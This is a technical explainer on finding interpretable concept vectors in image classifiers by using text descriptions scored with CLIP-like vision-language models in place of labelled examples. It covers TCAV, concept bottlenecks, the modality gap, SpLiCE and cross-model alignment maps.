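# Estimating concept vectors from text with vision-language models

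## Concept vectors and the cost of labelled examples

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal representation that corresponds to something a person can name, such as stripes, a yellow beak or a bone spur on an x-ray. Researchers use concept vectors mostly on image classifiers, to test whether the predicted class depends on the concept. The standard method for finding a concept vector requires a new set of hand-labelled example images for each concept. Since 2022, a number of researchers have tried to avoid this labelling. They describe the concept in words and use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, to measure how well the description fits each image in a large unlabelled set. The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

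The labelled method came first, and it shows what a written description has to replace.

### A direction for stripes

An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. For a chosen intermediate layer, let h(x) be the list of d numbers it produces on image x, which is a vector in d-dimensional space. Convolutional layers produce a grid of width by height by channels, which is flattened into a single list. The layers after the chosen one compute a function zₖ that maps h(x) to the logit for class k. The network under study is called the target model.

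Single entries of h(x) often have no meaning that a person could name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked instead for a direction in the whole space. The user picks a concept, say "striped", and gathers a set of images that show it and a set of random images. The user then records the target model's h(x) for every image and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the concept images. Much of the literature uses Kim's name for it, concept activation vector (CAV). The method does not change the target model, and the concept need not be one of the model's classes or appear among its training labels.

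The concept activation of image x is the product h(x) · v, or the cosine of the angle between h(x) and v. It measures how far the image's representation lies in the direction of the concept. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their cosine with a vector fitted to photographs of chief executives, and the top three were pinstripes. A concept vector captures whatever its example pictures have in common, which for chief executives includes suits.

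Concept activation leaves open whether the prediction depends on the concept. For that, one nudges the representation a little way along v and watches the logit of class k. The rate of change is the directional derivative:

Sₖ(x) = lim(ε→0) [ zₖ(h(x) + εv) − zₖ(h(x)) ] / ε = ∇zₖ(h(x)) · v

A positive Sₖ(x) means that a small step towards "striped" raises the logit. To get one number for a whole class, Kim and colleagues report the share of class k images for which Sₖ(x) is positive. They call the procedure testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) and the share the TCAV score.

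If the layer has only two numbers and the vector for stripes is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, an image with h(x) = (2, 1) has a concept activation of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the gradients of the zebra logit at the representations of four zebra photographs are (1, 0.5), (0.5, −0.25), (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), their dot products with v are 1.0, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.5. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The 0.1 counts as much as the 1.0 because only the sign matters. Turning v by about 13 degrees, to (0.4, 0.92), changes the second product to −0.03, so the score falls to 0.5, the average for a random direction.

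If only a linear map connects the layer just before the output to the logits, the gradient at that layer is the same for every image, so the TCAV score of a class can only be 0 or 1. Scores between 0 and 1 are possible only at earlier layers.

Any set of images yields a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that the mean TCAV score is 0.5. On GoogLeNet, a widely used classifier, this test removed a spurious "dotted" result for zebras and left "striped" as the most important texture. The same runs linked "red" to fire engines and "female" to aprons, a gender stereotype.

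They also built a test where the right answer was roughly known, training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture. For one network the word always named the class, while for the others a random word replaced it at a fixed rate. A network that still does well on pictures without captions must be using the picture. The networks did so for cabs at every noise level, but results for cucumbers varied, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. Fifty people were also shown saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction, for two of these networks. They correctly picked whether the picture or the caption was more important 52 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. The test is small and its ground truth is inferred from accuracy, but it checks the score against something other than intuition.

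A classifier trained on a frozen network's activations can pick up a correlation with the concept that the network never uses, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. This objection applies to all of these methods. TCAV partly addresses it by taking the derivative through the target model's own later layers. But the result still depends on the concept vector's direction, and the direction that best detects a concept in a representation may not be the one along which the representation changes when the concept appears.

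### A layer made of concepts

One can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which a network g turns the image x into k numbers, one per named concept, and a second network f predicts the class from those numbers alone, giving f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, they resize one of its layers to k neurons and add a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept.

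There are three ways to train the two halves. The independent bottleneck fits g to the concept labels and, separately, f to the true concept values. The sequential bottleneck fits g first, then trains f on g's predictions. The joint bottleneck trains both at once, minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. On photographs of 200 bird species, the standard network misclassified 17.5 per cent, the joint bottleneck 19.9 per cent, and the independent and sequential bottlenecks about 24 per cent. On knee x-rays graded for arthritis from 0 to 3, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441.

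The restriction lets a person correct the model's concept predictions. If the model mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can overwrite the predicted value for that concept, and f will recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by putting in the true values of two of the ten x-ray concepts, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set very low, the neurons had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, and correcting them made the grades slightly less accurate. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three papers on a related fault called information leakage, in which bottlenecks let through information other than the named concepts.

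Each training example must include an image, its class, and a value for every concept, a requirement that Koh and colleagues name as the drawback of their method. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes, or about 3.7 million judgements. Each judgement came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and workers differed over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The answers were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species (if more than half the crows are marked as having black wings, all crows are) and then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species. This left a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, with no separate labels for individual birds.

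X-ray labels come from radiologists and can't be crowdsourced. Koh and colleagues left out eight of the 18 recorded clinical features because each was absent from at least 95 per cent of the training data, leaving too few positive cases to learn from.

Koh and colleagues tried leaving the network unchanged and fitting concept vectors to it afterwards. Linear classifiers on the standard bird network got 9 per cent of concept values wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck. On the x-rays, their average correlation with the true values was 0.72, against 0.84 for the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues add that even a vector that predicts a concept well doesn't show how to change that concept alone inside the network. They conclude that whoever knows the relevant concepts in advance should train with them, which is sound advice for people who have the labels. The linear classifiers were also fitted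 with labels, so the comparison provides no evidence for fitting vectors without them.

### What the labels buy

A concept vector needs far fewer labels than a concept bottleneck. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, collected with a search engine, and found that the "arms" concept mattered most for dumbbells, as earlier visualisations had suggested. Thirty pictures are easy to collect for one concept, but a thousand concepts would need 30,000, and 30 per concept may not be enough.

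*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) plots the quality of labelled vectors, on two measures, against the number of training images, and quality is low when there are few images. Concept accuracy is the share of held-out images, of the vector's concept and of others, that the vector classifies correctly. Concept-to-class accuracy is the average cosine between a concept vector and the gradient of the logit for a class with a closely related name. With ten positive and ten negative images per concept, the ordinary labelled vector reached a concept accuracy of roughly 65 to 73 per cent, depending on the target model, compared with 50 per cent for chance.

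Even Broden, the dataset that most of this research uses, has few images per concept. It has 63,305 images for 1,197 visual concepts, or about 50 each, and many images show several concepts at once. When Huang and colleagues kept only images with a single concept, 17,746 images remained, covering 468 concepts, fewer than half of the original number.

The other ingredient, the random images, takes almost no effort to collect. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study how much the vector changes when the concept images stay fixed and a new set of N random images is drawn. They measure this variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's d entries, and prove that it falls roughly as 1/N under mild conditions. For instance, the random images must surround the average concept image in the representation, and the fitted vector must converge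 to a limit. Using ten times as many random images therefore cuts the variance to about a tenth.

The simplest estimator skips the classifier and subtracts the mean representation of N independently drawn random images from the mean representation of the concept images. The concept images are the same every time, so the estimator's variance comes only from the random images. It equals tr(Σ_z)/N, where Σ_z is the covariance of the random images' representations and tr sums its diagonal. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as 1/N for logistic regression and support vector machines. In their experiments, with N between 10 and 300, this rate held approximately for images, tables, text and vision-language models.

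The fixed concept images carry a good deal of weight in that result. If one treats the n pictures of stripes as a draw from all the pictures of stripes there might have been, the variance of the difference of means becomes

tr(Σ_x)/n + tr(Σ_z)/N

with Σ_x the covariance of the concept images' representations, and no number of random images will shrink the first term. With ten striped pictures and ten thousand random ones, the vector comes out nearly the same on every run and may still be a vector for pedestrian crossings. Wenkmann and Garreau make no claim to the contrary; they say that their subject is stability and that they do not settle which estimator serves best in later use. But it does locate the expense. The scarce thing is the set of positive examples, and that is what a description would have to stand in for.

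Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score, unlike that of the vector, often stops falling as N grows. They attribute this to borderline images, whose directional derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction of v flips its sign, as with the second zebra above. Averaging the scores of s independent runs reduces the variance as 1/s. They recommend using one large random set to estimate the vector, and many runs with modest sets to estimate the score.

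### A sentence in place of a labelled set

CLIP offers a substitute for the positive examples because of how it was trained. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They trained two networks from scratch, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear map into the same space, so images and sentences become vectors of the same length, called embeddings.

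The training task is to work out which text belongs to which image. Take a batch of B pairs, scale all embeddings to length 1, and let sᵢⱼ be the cosine between image i and text j, multiplied by a factor that the training also adjusts. The loss is

L = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log( exp sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp sᵢⱼ ) + log( exp sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp sⱼᵢ ) ]

The first logarithm is large and negative when some other text fits image i better than its own text does. The second is large and negative when some other image fits text i better than its own image does. Lowering the loss pulls the true pairs together and pushes the B² − B false pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the loss compared each image with its own text and 32,767 others.

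After training, the cosine between the embeddings of an image and a sentence measures how well the two match. When the sentence describes a concept, this cosine is the image's concept score. To classify an image, the model embeds a short description of each class and picks the class whose description is closest to the image. CLIP reached 76.2 per cent accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of them.

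Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure is a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, and that the text encoder generates its weights. The embedding of "a photo of stripes" is therefore already a concept vector. Nobody had to collect pictures of stripes to obtain it, because CLIP had already learned from captioned images on the internet.

For each of a range of datasets, Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features needs to match one made from text. The median was 5.4 and the mean 20.8. ImageNet required 16 and one dataset required 184, while on two others (flower species and satellite photographs) training on a single labelled image per class already gave better results than using text. They suggest that text does well against small samples because it names the concept directly. A single picture of a zebra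 could be an example of stripes, an animal or dry grass, and the picture alone doesn't show which is meant.

A median of 5.4 labelled examples is small. It is fewer than the ten positive images that Huang and colleagues found inadequate, although the comparison is weak because the two figures come from different tasks and representations. On most datasets, the text-made classifier also trailed one trained on all the available labels by 10 to 25 points. Text is still attractive because it takes seconds to write a thousand descriptions, and CLIP can score any number of unlabelled images against each of them. The scores are mediocre, but they can cover a great many cases.

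Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at counting objects, recognising traffic signs, reading satellite images and spotting tumours in lymph node tissue. The weakness on tumours is a particular problem because expert labels cost most in medicine. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that OpenAI never released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so outsiders cannot look up how often a given concept appeared in the captions. Others have since trained open versions, some on a reconstruction of the data and some on LAION, a public collection whose makers filtered it with the original CLIP.

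The largest obstacle is that the vector for "a photo of stripes" lies in CLIP's space, while the target model's space has a different number of dimensions and unrelated axes. One therefore cannot take the dot product of that vector with the target model's activations. The usual solution relies on a pool of unlabelled images that both networks can process. One can use the pool to fit a map between the two spaces or, as Huang and colleagues do, to fit a vector in the target model whose concept activations approximate CLIP's scores.

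### Explaining, building, correcting

Lee and colleagues find that concept vectors and bottleneck models both need concept labels, and report that researchers working on bottleneck models had begun to use CLIP to avoid this need. The criteria for success depend on the purpose.

Explaining an existing model requires a concept vector that reflects what the model does and doesn't represent. If an x-ray model doesn't represent calcification internally, the right result is a bad vector or none. Labelled examples reveal this problem, because the classifier used to find the vector fails on held-out images. A vector derived from text can't be checked this way unless someone labels a few images, and CLIP returns a score for any sentence, whether or not the x-ray model represents the concept.

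An interpretable model needs concept values that describe the image accurately, because a doctor will read them and may overrule them, and it must predict the class from those values alone. What the original network represented matters less. Here the concept scores replace the 3.7 million judgements about birds, and any systematic error in the scores becomes part of the new model.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and found that for grade 1 it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. Making that correction requires a vector that stands for aneurysms both in the world and in the network, because training against a vector that stands for something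 else would remove a feature the network was right to use.

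## Turning a description into scores on images

Every method that does without labels, whether it explains, builds or corrects a model, starts by filling in the same table. The table has a row for each image in the unlabelled pool, called a probe image, and a column for each concept description. Each cell holds the image's concept score for that description. Filling in the table takes little compute. With 50,000 images and 1,000 descriptions, CLIP runs 51,000 times, once per image and once per description, and each of the 50 million scores is then a single dot product.

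The scores are harder to interpret than to compute. A score of 0.24 for "striped" means little without other images' scores for "striped", and it can't be compared directly with a score of 0.27 for "animal". Most of the work in this step is choosing the descriptions and making their scores comparable.

### Choosing the concepts

A method can only report concepts that are on its list of descriptions, or concept vocabulary. In a specialist field, an expert can write a short, relevant list, but it will omit concepts the expert didn't anticipate.

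A longer description can come from existing documents. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024), a method for testing classifiers with vectors made from text, took 5,000 random sentences from the clinical reports that accompany a large collection of chest x-rays. It embedded them with BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images. A sentence from a report can mix several concepts, which the model then combines into one vector. For example, one sentence mentions an enlarged heart and an artificial valve, and adds that neither has changed, which no single x-ray can show.

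For everyday photographs, Nicolson and colleagues asked a small language model for concepts instead. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they used three prompts, asking for the things most often seen around it, its visual parts, and the broader categories it belongs to. The answers overlap heavily, so they filtered them:

- They removed "a", "an" and "the", and plurals of words already on the list.
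- They dropped every concept longer than two words.
- They compared the text embeddings of the remaining concepts and, wherever a group had cosines above 0.9, kept only the shortest.

If "bike" and "bicycle" have a cosine of 0.93, for example, only "bike" is kept. The rule saves work and keeps a ranking from filling up with synonyms, but it relies on CLIP embeddings to identify synonyms, and they represent negation poorly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, measured the cosine between the embeddings of a word and the same word preceded by "not". The average was 0.87, with a spread of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.9 would merge some concepts with their negations. Descriptions of absence are a bad idea even without this rule, because if "not striped" has nearly the same embedding as "striped", it will score highest on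 striped images.

Bhalla and colleagues built their vocabulary from the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of the public LAION collection. They applied the same 0.9 threshold to near-duplicates and dropped any phrase whose embedding was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings. This vocabulary doesn't depend on a task or on text a language model generated for one. When they replaced it with a vocabulary that earlier researchers had generated with language models, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell significantly.

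That result may depend more on the list's size than on its source. Bhalla and colleagues also tried 10,000 words from the captions of MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs, and these worked almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words lowered the accuracy. Frequent words also fail for specialised subjects. Many ImageNet classes are animals with long or rare names, such as the American Staffordshire terrier, and adding the class names to the list improved performance significantly.

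### Wording the description

CLIP was trained on captions, and captions are rarely a bare noun, so researchers normally put the concept into a template such as "a photo of a …". The template can also clarify an ambiguous word. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, a study of CLIP on ten image datasets, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) add "flower" after the class name for flower photographs, so that "bird of paradise" clearly means the plant. For aerial images, they use "a satellite photo of a …".

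Since no single wording is obviously right, one can embed several and average them. Let t₁ to tₘ be the embeddings of m wordings, each of length 1. The description's embedding is their mean, rescaled to length 1:

t = (t₁ + … + tₘ) / ‖t₁ + … + tₘ‖

An image's cosine with t equals the average of its cosines with the m wordings, divided by the length of their mean vector before it is scaled to unit length. That length is the same for every image, so t ranks images for one concept by their average cosine, but the length can differ between concepts. If all pairs of wordings have cosine r, the length is √((1 + (m − 1)r)/m). With five wordings, that is 0.96 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.7. An image whose cosines average 0.24 for both concepts would therefore score 0.250 for the one with similar wordings and 0.275 for the one with varied wordings, although it fits both equally well.

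The benefit may be small. Sato and colleagues had a language model write five descriptions of each CIFAR-100 class, mentioning features that help distinguish it from other objects. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest averaged description raised accuracy from 62.3 to 63.5 per cent.

### The modality gap

The embeddings of an image and a sentence are some distance apart even when the sentence describes the image perfectly. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and their captions with CLIP and found images in one region of the space and text in another. They named this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. It was 0.82, on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart.

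The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings exists before training starts. A deep network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an image network with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so they start in different cones, and training does not bring them together. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss went up. They also trained two models from scratch on MSCOCO. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in a model that started with the gap almost closed.

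It is less certain why the loss is lower with a gap. In a simulation with six image-text pairs on a sphere, a gap lowered the loss only when some images lay closer to another image's text than to their own, which often happens with real captions. The result also depended on the factor that multiplies the cosines during training, which is 100 in the finished CLIP. With a much smaller factor, closing the gap lowered the loss.

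For the table of scores, the important consequence is that each column has its own baseline. Write ē for the mean image embedding and t̄ for the mean text embedding. An image embedding is then ē + e′, where e′ is what distinguishes this image from the average, and a description's embedding is t̄ + t′. The score splits into

(ē + e′) · t = ē · t + e′ · t̄ + e′ · t′

Only e′ · t′ measures the match between a specific image and a specific description. The term ē · t measures how close the description is to images in general. It is the same for every image, so it can't change the order of images within a column, but it can easily change the order of concepts within a row. The term e′ · t̄ raises or lowers all of one image's scores by the same amount, so it can change the order of images within a column but not the order of concepts within a row.

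In principle, then, comparisons between images also have a nuisance term. It tends to do less harm because probe images are usually photographs of a similar kind, whereas descriptions differ in length, frequency and generality. CLIP does well at choosing among ImageNet's class names, which are all nouns in the same template. Comparing "striped" with "animal" is harder, especially since both can be true of the same image.

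Suppose the probe images are a zebra, a tabby cat and a plain brown horse, with these invented scores. Standardising a column means subtracting its mean from each score and dividing by its standard deviation.

| Image | "Striped", raw | "Animal", raw | "Striped", standardised | "Animal", standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Tabby cat | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
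| Brown horse | 0.19 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −1.41 |

"Animal" has the highest raw score for all three images, including the zebra. After standardising, "striped" leads for the zebra, by 1.14 to 0.71. Huang and colleagues use Gaussian distributions to address a related mismatch of scale when they fit vectors to CLIP's scores.

The horse now has −1.41 for "animal", although it is as much an animal as the other two. A standardised score only measures where an image stands among the probe images. If all of them show animals, standardising turns a difference of 0.01 that may be noise into a difference of two standard deviations. At least one image will also get a high score for a concept that none of them shows.

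### Centring, and a short list of concepts per image

Subtracting the mean of a column has the same effect as subtracting ē from every image embedding, because both remove ē · t. Subtracting t̄ from every description embedding then removes e′ · t̄. Doing both and rescaling the results to length 1 is known as mean-centring. In the example above, subtracting the column means alone would have put "striped" ahead for the zebra, 0.023 to 0.003.

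Bhalla and colleagues centre both the image and text embeddings, taking the image mean from MSCOCO photographs and the text mean from their vocabulary. Before centring, the average cosine similarity was around 0.3 between two images or two captions, and about 0 between an image and a caption. After centring, all these averages were 0.

They then go beyond the table of scores. Their method, SpLiCE, expresses a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings. Let z be the centred image embedding, C the matrix whose columns are the 15,000 centred concept embeddings, and w a list of 15,000 weights, none of them negative. Ideally one would find the smallest set of concepts whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as z. There are far too many sets to try, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem:

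minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σᵢ wᵢ over all w ≥ 0

The squared distance favours a good fit, and the penalty pushes most weights to exactly 0. With λ at about 0.2 to 0.3, each image had between 5 and 20 concepts with nonzero weights.

Each concept's weight here depends on the other concepts, whereas the scores in the table are computed separately for each concept. Suppose the centred embeddings of "zebra" and "striped" have a cosine of 0.8, and an image has a cosine of 0.5 with "zebra" and 0.42 with "striped". With λ = 0.2, "zebra" on its own gets a weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It then accounts for 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the image's match with "striped", which leaves 0.18. That is less than λ, so "striped" gets a weight of zero.

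This makes SpLiCE's output a concise caption but a poor detector of stripes. The lists that Bhalla and colleagues obtained consist mostly of nouns, and they suspect the same cause, since "lemon" is a shorter way to say "yellow" and "fruit". The plain scores are better for finding a vector for a texture or a colour, because a zero in SpLiCE may only mean that a noun already accounts for the property.

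The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. It can't be read as the opposite concept either, because antonyms don't generally point in opposite directions in CLIP. Over 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine after centring was 0.14, whereas opposite directions have a cosine of −1. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the fit improved slightly, but the concepts matched the images' human-written captions less well.

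To test how much information the short lists preserve, they rebuilt each embedding from 20 to 35 concepts and classified it by the nearest class description. Accuracy stayed at 96 per cent on STL10, a simple set of ten classes, and went from 67 to 66 per cent on SUN397, a large set of scenes. It dropped from 92 to 83 per cent on VOC 2007, a set of everyday objects. In a user study, people rated the top six concepts for twenty ImageNet pictures as more relevant and more informative than the explanations from two bottleneck methods. These ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks, not whether CLIP uses those concepts.

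The rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals in cosine similarity than embeddings built from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to aspects of the original embeddings that carry no meaning. The rebuilt embeddings could also be missing meaning that no one- or two-word phrase captures, such as how objects are arranged. Classification accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations because it only tests for the class.

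SpLiCE is useful for editing and auditing. On photographs of celebrities, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero cut the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy on gender only fell from 97 to 96. In CIFAR-100's "woman" class, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. Bhalla and colleagues checked by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis, underwear or partial undress, so the bias was in the data. For ImageNet's "kimono" class, the seventh most common concept was "doll", but every photograph showed a real person, so the bias was in CLIP. One has to look at the images to tell these two kinds of bias apart.

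### When closing the gap backfires

Liang and colleagues tested how accuracy changes when the two regions are moved closer together or farther apart. With g = ē − t̄, they subtracted αg from each image embedding, added αg to each text embedding, and rescaled. Changing the gap improved accuracy on all five of their datasets, by between 0.1 and 2.4 points, but a wider gap worked best on three of them, and they didn't recommend closing it.

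Sato and colleagues explain why the shift can do harm. Before rescaling, the shifted score is

(e − αg) · (t + αg) = e · t + α e · g − α g · t − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, the only added term that differs between descriptions is −α g · t, which expands to α(t̄ · t − ē · t). The shift therefore removes some of the unwanted baseline ē · t, but it also adds a bonus, t̄ · t, for descriptions close to the average description. A class with a generic description gets this bonus on every image.

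They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 on ten datasets. A small correction often improved accuracy. At α = 0.5, where the two means coincide before rescaling, accuracy was on average 15.1 points lower than with no correction. Predictions became concentrated on a few classes, a failure that Sato and colleagues call prediction-level hubness. At the worst settings, five classes per dataset received an average of 67 per cent of the images that CLIP had classified correctly before the shift but misclassified after it. Two of the datasets have only ten classes, which inflates that average, but the pattern also holds on ImageNet.

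The term −g · t, which can be computed without looking at any predictions, indicated which classes would attract more of them. Its rank correlation with the number of predictions per class was 0.74 on average. When Sato and colleagues subtracted this bias from the scores at α = 0.5, predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered on most. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least for this kind of shift. CLIPRefine, which trains CLIP further, narrowed the gap without concentrating the predictions. A larger version of CLIP still lost 10.5 points on average at α = 0.5.

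They also tested centring by applying it after the shift. As α changed, accuracy on a dataset varied by 18.5 points on average without centring, and by at most 0.7 points with it. This stability is nearly inevitable, since subtracting the mean removes any constant the shift added. Sato and colleagues note that the cancellation would be exact without the rescaling between the two steps.

On unshifted embeddings, centring lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on flowers and raised it by 4.1 on satellite images, or by 15.3 when the satellite classes had the generic "a photo of a …" template. Sato and colleagues regard centring as a diagnostic and don't recommend it as an improvement. Their results concern picking one class from a fixed list, and they make no claim about retrieving images for a description. Adding a constant to all of a concept's scores doesn't change how its images rank, so the shift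 does less harm to a method that only ranks images within each concept, and centring has less to offer it.

Matching the means may not close the gap. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of six vision-language models. Like SpLiCE, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions, but it learns the directions from data and they have no names. The training encouraged an image and its caption to use the same directions at similar strength. Most of the resulting directions were active for both images and text. Others were active for only one and carried information such as bad cropping in images.

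Deleting the directions specific to images or to text merged the two regions and mostly preserved the ability to match images with captions, whereas shifting the means left the regions clearly apart. The gap therefore appears to be more than a constant offset, although a few strong directions that act like constants account for much of it. However, all the results are for the autoencoders' reproductions of the embeddings, which capture only 74 to 89 per cent of the variance. The measured loss in retrieval was about 0.02 or less for five models, but 0.125 for the smaller of the two original CLIP models, the one Sato and colleagues used for their main experiments.

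Researchers still choose how to score images largely by trial and error. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) hides a concept in an image to see how a model's output changes, and it uses cosine scores to find 50 images for each concept. Before scoring, it subtracts a mean text embedding from each description's embedding, which removes the part of the score that favours the same images whatever the concept. It then makes the descriptions' embeddings perpendicular to one another, because a model may give "baldness" and "male" similar embeddings. If V is the matrix with the descriptions' embeddings as columns, the adjusted matrix is V(VᵀV)^(−1/2).

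Tokas and colleagues warn that, depending on the vision-language model, either step may be unnecessary or may add noise. The second step also works for a few dozen facial features but not for a vocabulary of 15,000 words, because a 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular vectors.

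## Mapping a whole representation to CLIP and back

Concept scores come from CLIP alone, so they contain no information about the target model. To relate the two models, one can run both on the same probe images and fit an alignment map, a linear function that predicts one model's representation of an image from the other's. Once the map is fitted, each new concept description requires only a pass through CLIP's text encoder.

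### One linear layer into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, map the target model's representation into CLIP's space and compare it with text there. Let h(x) be the target model's representation of image x and e(x) CLIP's embedding of the same image. They look for a matrix A and an offset a that minimise the average squared error over N probe images:

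(1/N) Σₓ ‖A h(x) + a − e(x)‖²

The method, which they call Text-to-Concept, has four steps:

1. Rescale the target model's representations to a fixed variance. In some models the numbers vary so little that rounding errors spoil the fit.
2. Run ImageNet's training images through both models and fit A and a. The class labels play no part, and about a fifth of the images is roughly enough.
3. Embed the description with CLIP, averaging over several templates, to get t.
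4. For any image, compute the cosine between A h(x) + a and t.

The comparison takes place in CLIP's space, but it also defines a concept vector in the target model's own space, because

(A h(x) + a) · t = h(x) · (Aᵀt) + a · t

The vector Aᵀt reads the concept out of h(x). If A is the exact least-squares solution, fitting a linear regression that predicts e(x) · t from h(x) gives the same vector. Fitting A amounts to running that regression for every possible description at once.

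Moayeri and colleagues chose a linear map because a more flexible function might change the meaning of its input. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variance in one model's representation that the map predicts from the other's. Many pairs of models had an R² above 0.6. They also measured retained accuracy by sending one model's representations through the map into a second model's final classifier, then dividing the resulting accuracy by the second model's own. Some vision transformers trained with labels were more accurate through another model's classifier than that model was itself.

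Maps out of CLIP worked less well than maps into it. Moayeri and colleagues attributed this to the difference in dimension, since predicting 2,048 numbers from 512 is harder than the reverse. They also tried mapping the text embedding into the target model's space and found this less effective, possibly for the same reason.

An R² of 0.6 leaves 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, and it is an average over all directions. The map may predict some directions almost perfectly and others hardly at all, so it can produce a poor vector for a given description even when its overall fit is respectable.

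### Which concepts come through

Moayeri and colleagues tested the vectors by using the mapped representations to classify images by description, as CLIP does. The CLIP model had about 80 million parameters. The other models had about 25 million each and were trained only on ImageNet. On a 17-way task with coarse ImageNet categories such as "turtle" and "lizard", vision transformers trained without labels reached 85 per cent accuracy.

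This shows that the categories can be read linearly from the representation, but not that the target model has a separate feature for each one. As with labelled vectors, correlations can mislead. For example, if skis and snow usually appear together in the probe images, the vector for "snow" may partly detect skis.

On digits, most models did only slightly better than chance. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial images was about twice as good as the others on handwritten digits, though still far behind CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models don't represent what separates one digit from another, because ImageNet doesn't require it. If so, the low accuracy correctly reflects something the models lack. But fitting the map to ImageNet photographs also provides little information about where digits belong in CLIP's space, and accuracy alone can't distinguish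 between the two causes.

Most of the models beat CLIP at naming colours. That test had 11 images, each a plain patch of one colour.

Moayeri and colleagues also trained the map directly to classify ImageNet images, using the text embeddings of the class names as fixed weights. Across the four models they compared, the resulting map was about 5 per cent more accurate on tasks close to ImageNet and about 11 per cent less accurate on unrelated ones, such as textures and hair colour. A map trained this way can discard anything that doesn't help separate the thousand classes, and training it requires class labels.

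RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, has labels for 28 attributes, which allow a direct check of the concepts. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. With a ResNet-50 as the target model, the average was 0.8, and 72 per cent of the attributes reached 0.75. Vectors for parts of objects did best, some almost perfectly, and colours did worst, so the plain patches were evidently a poor guide to colours in photographs.

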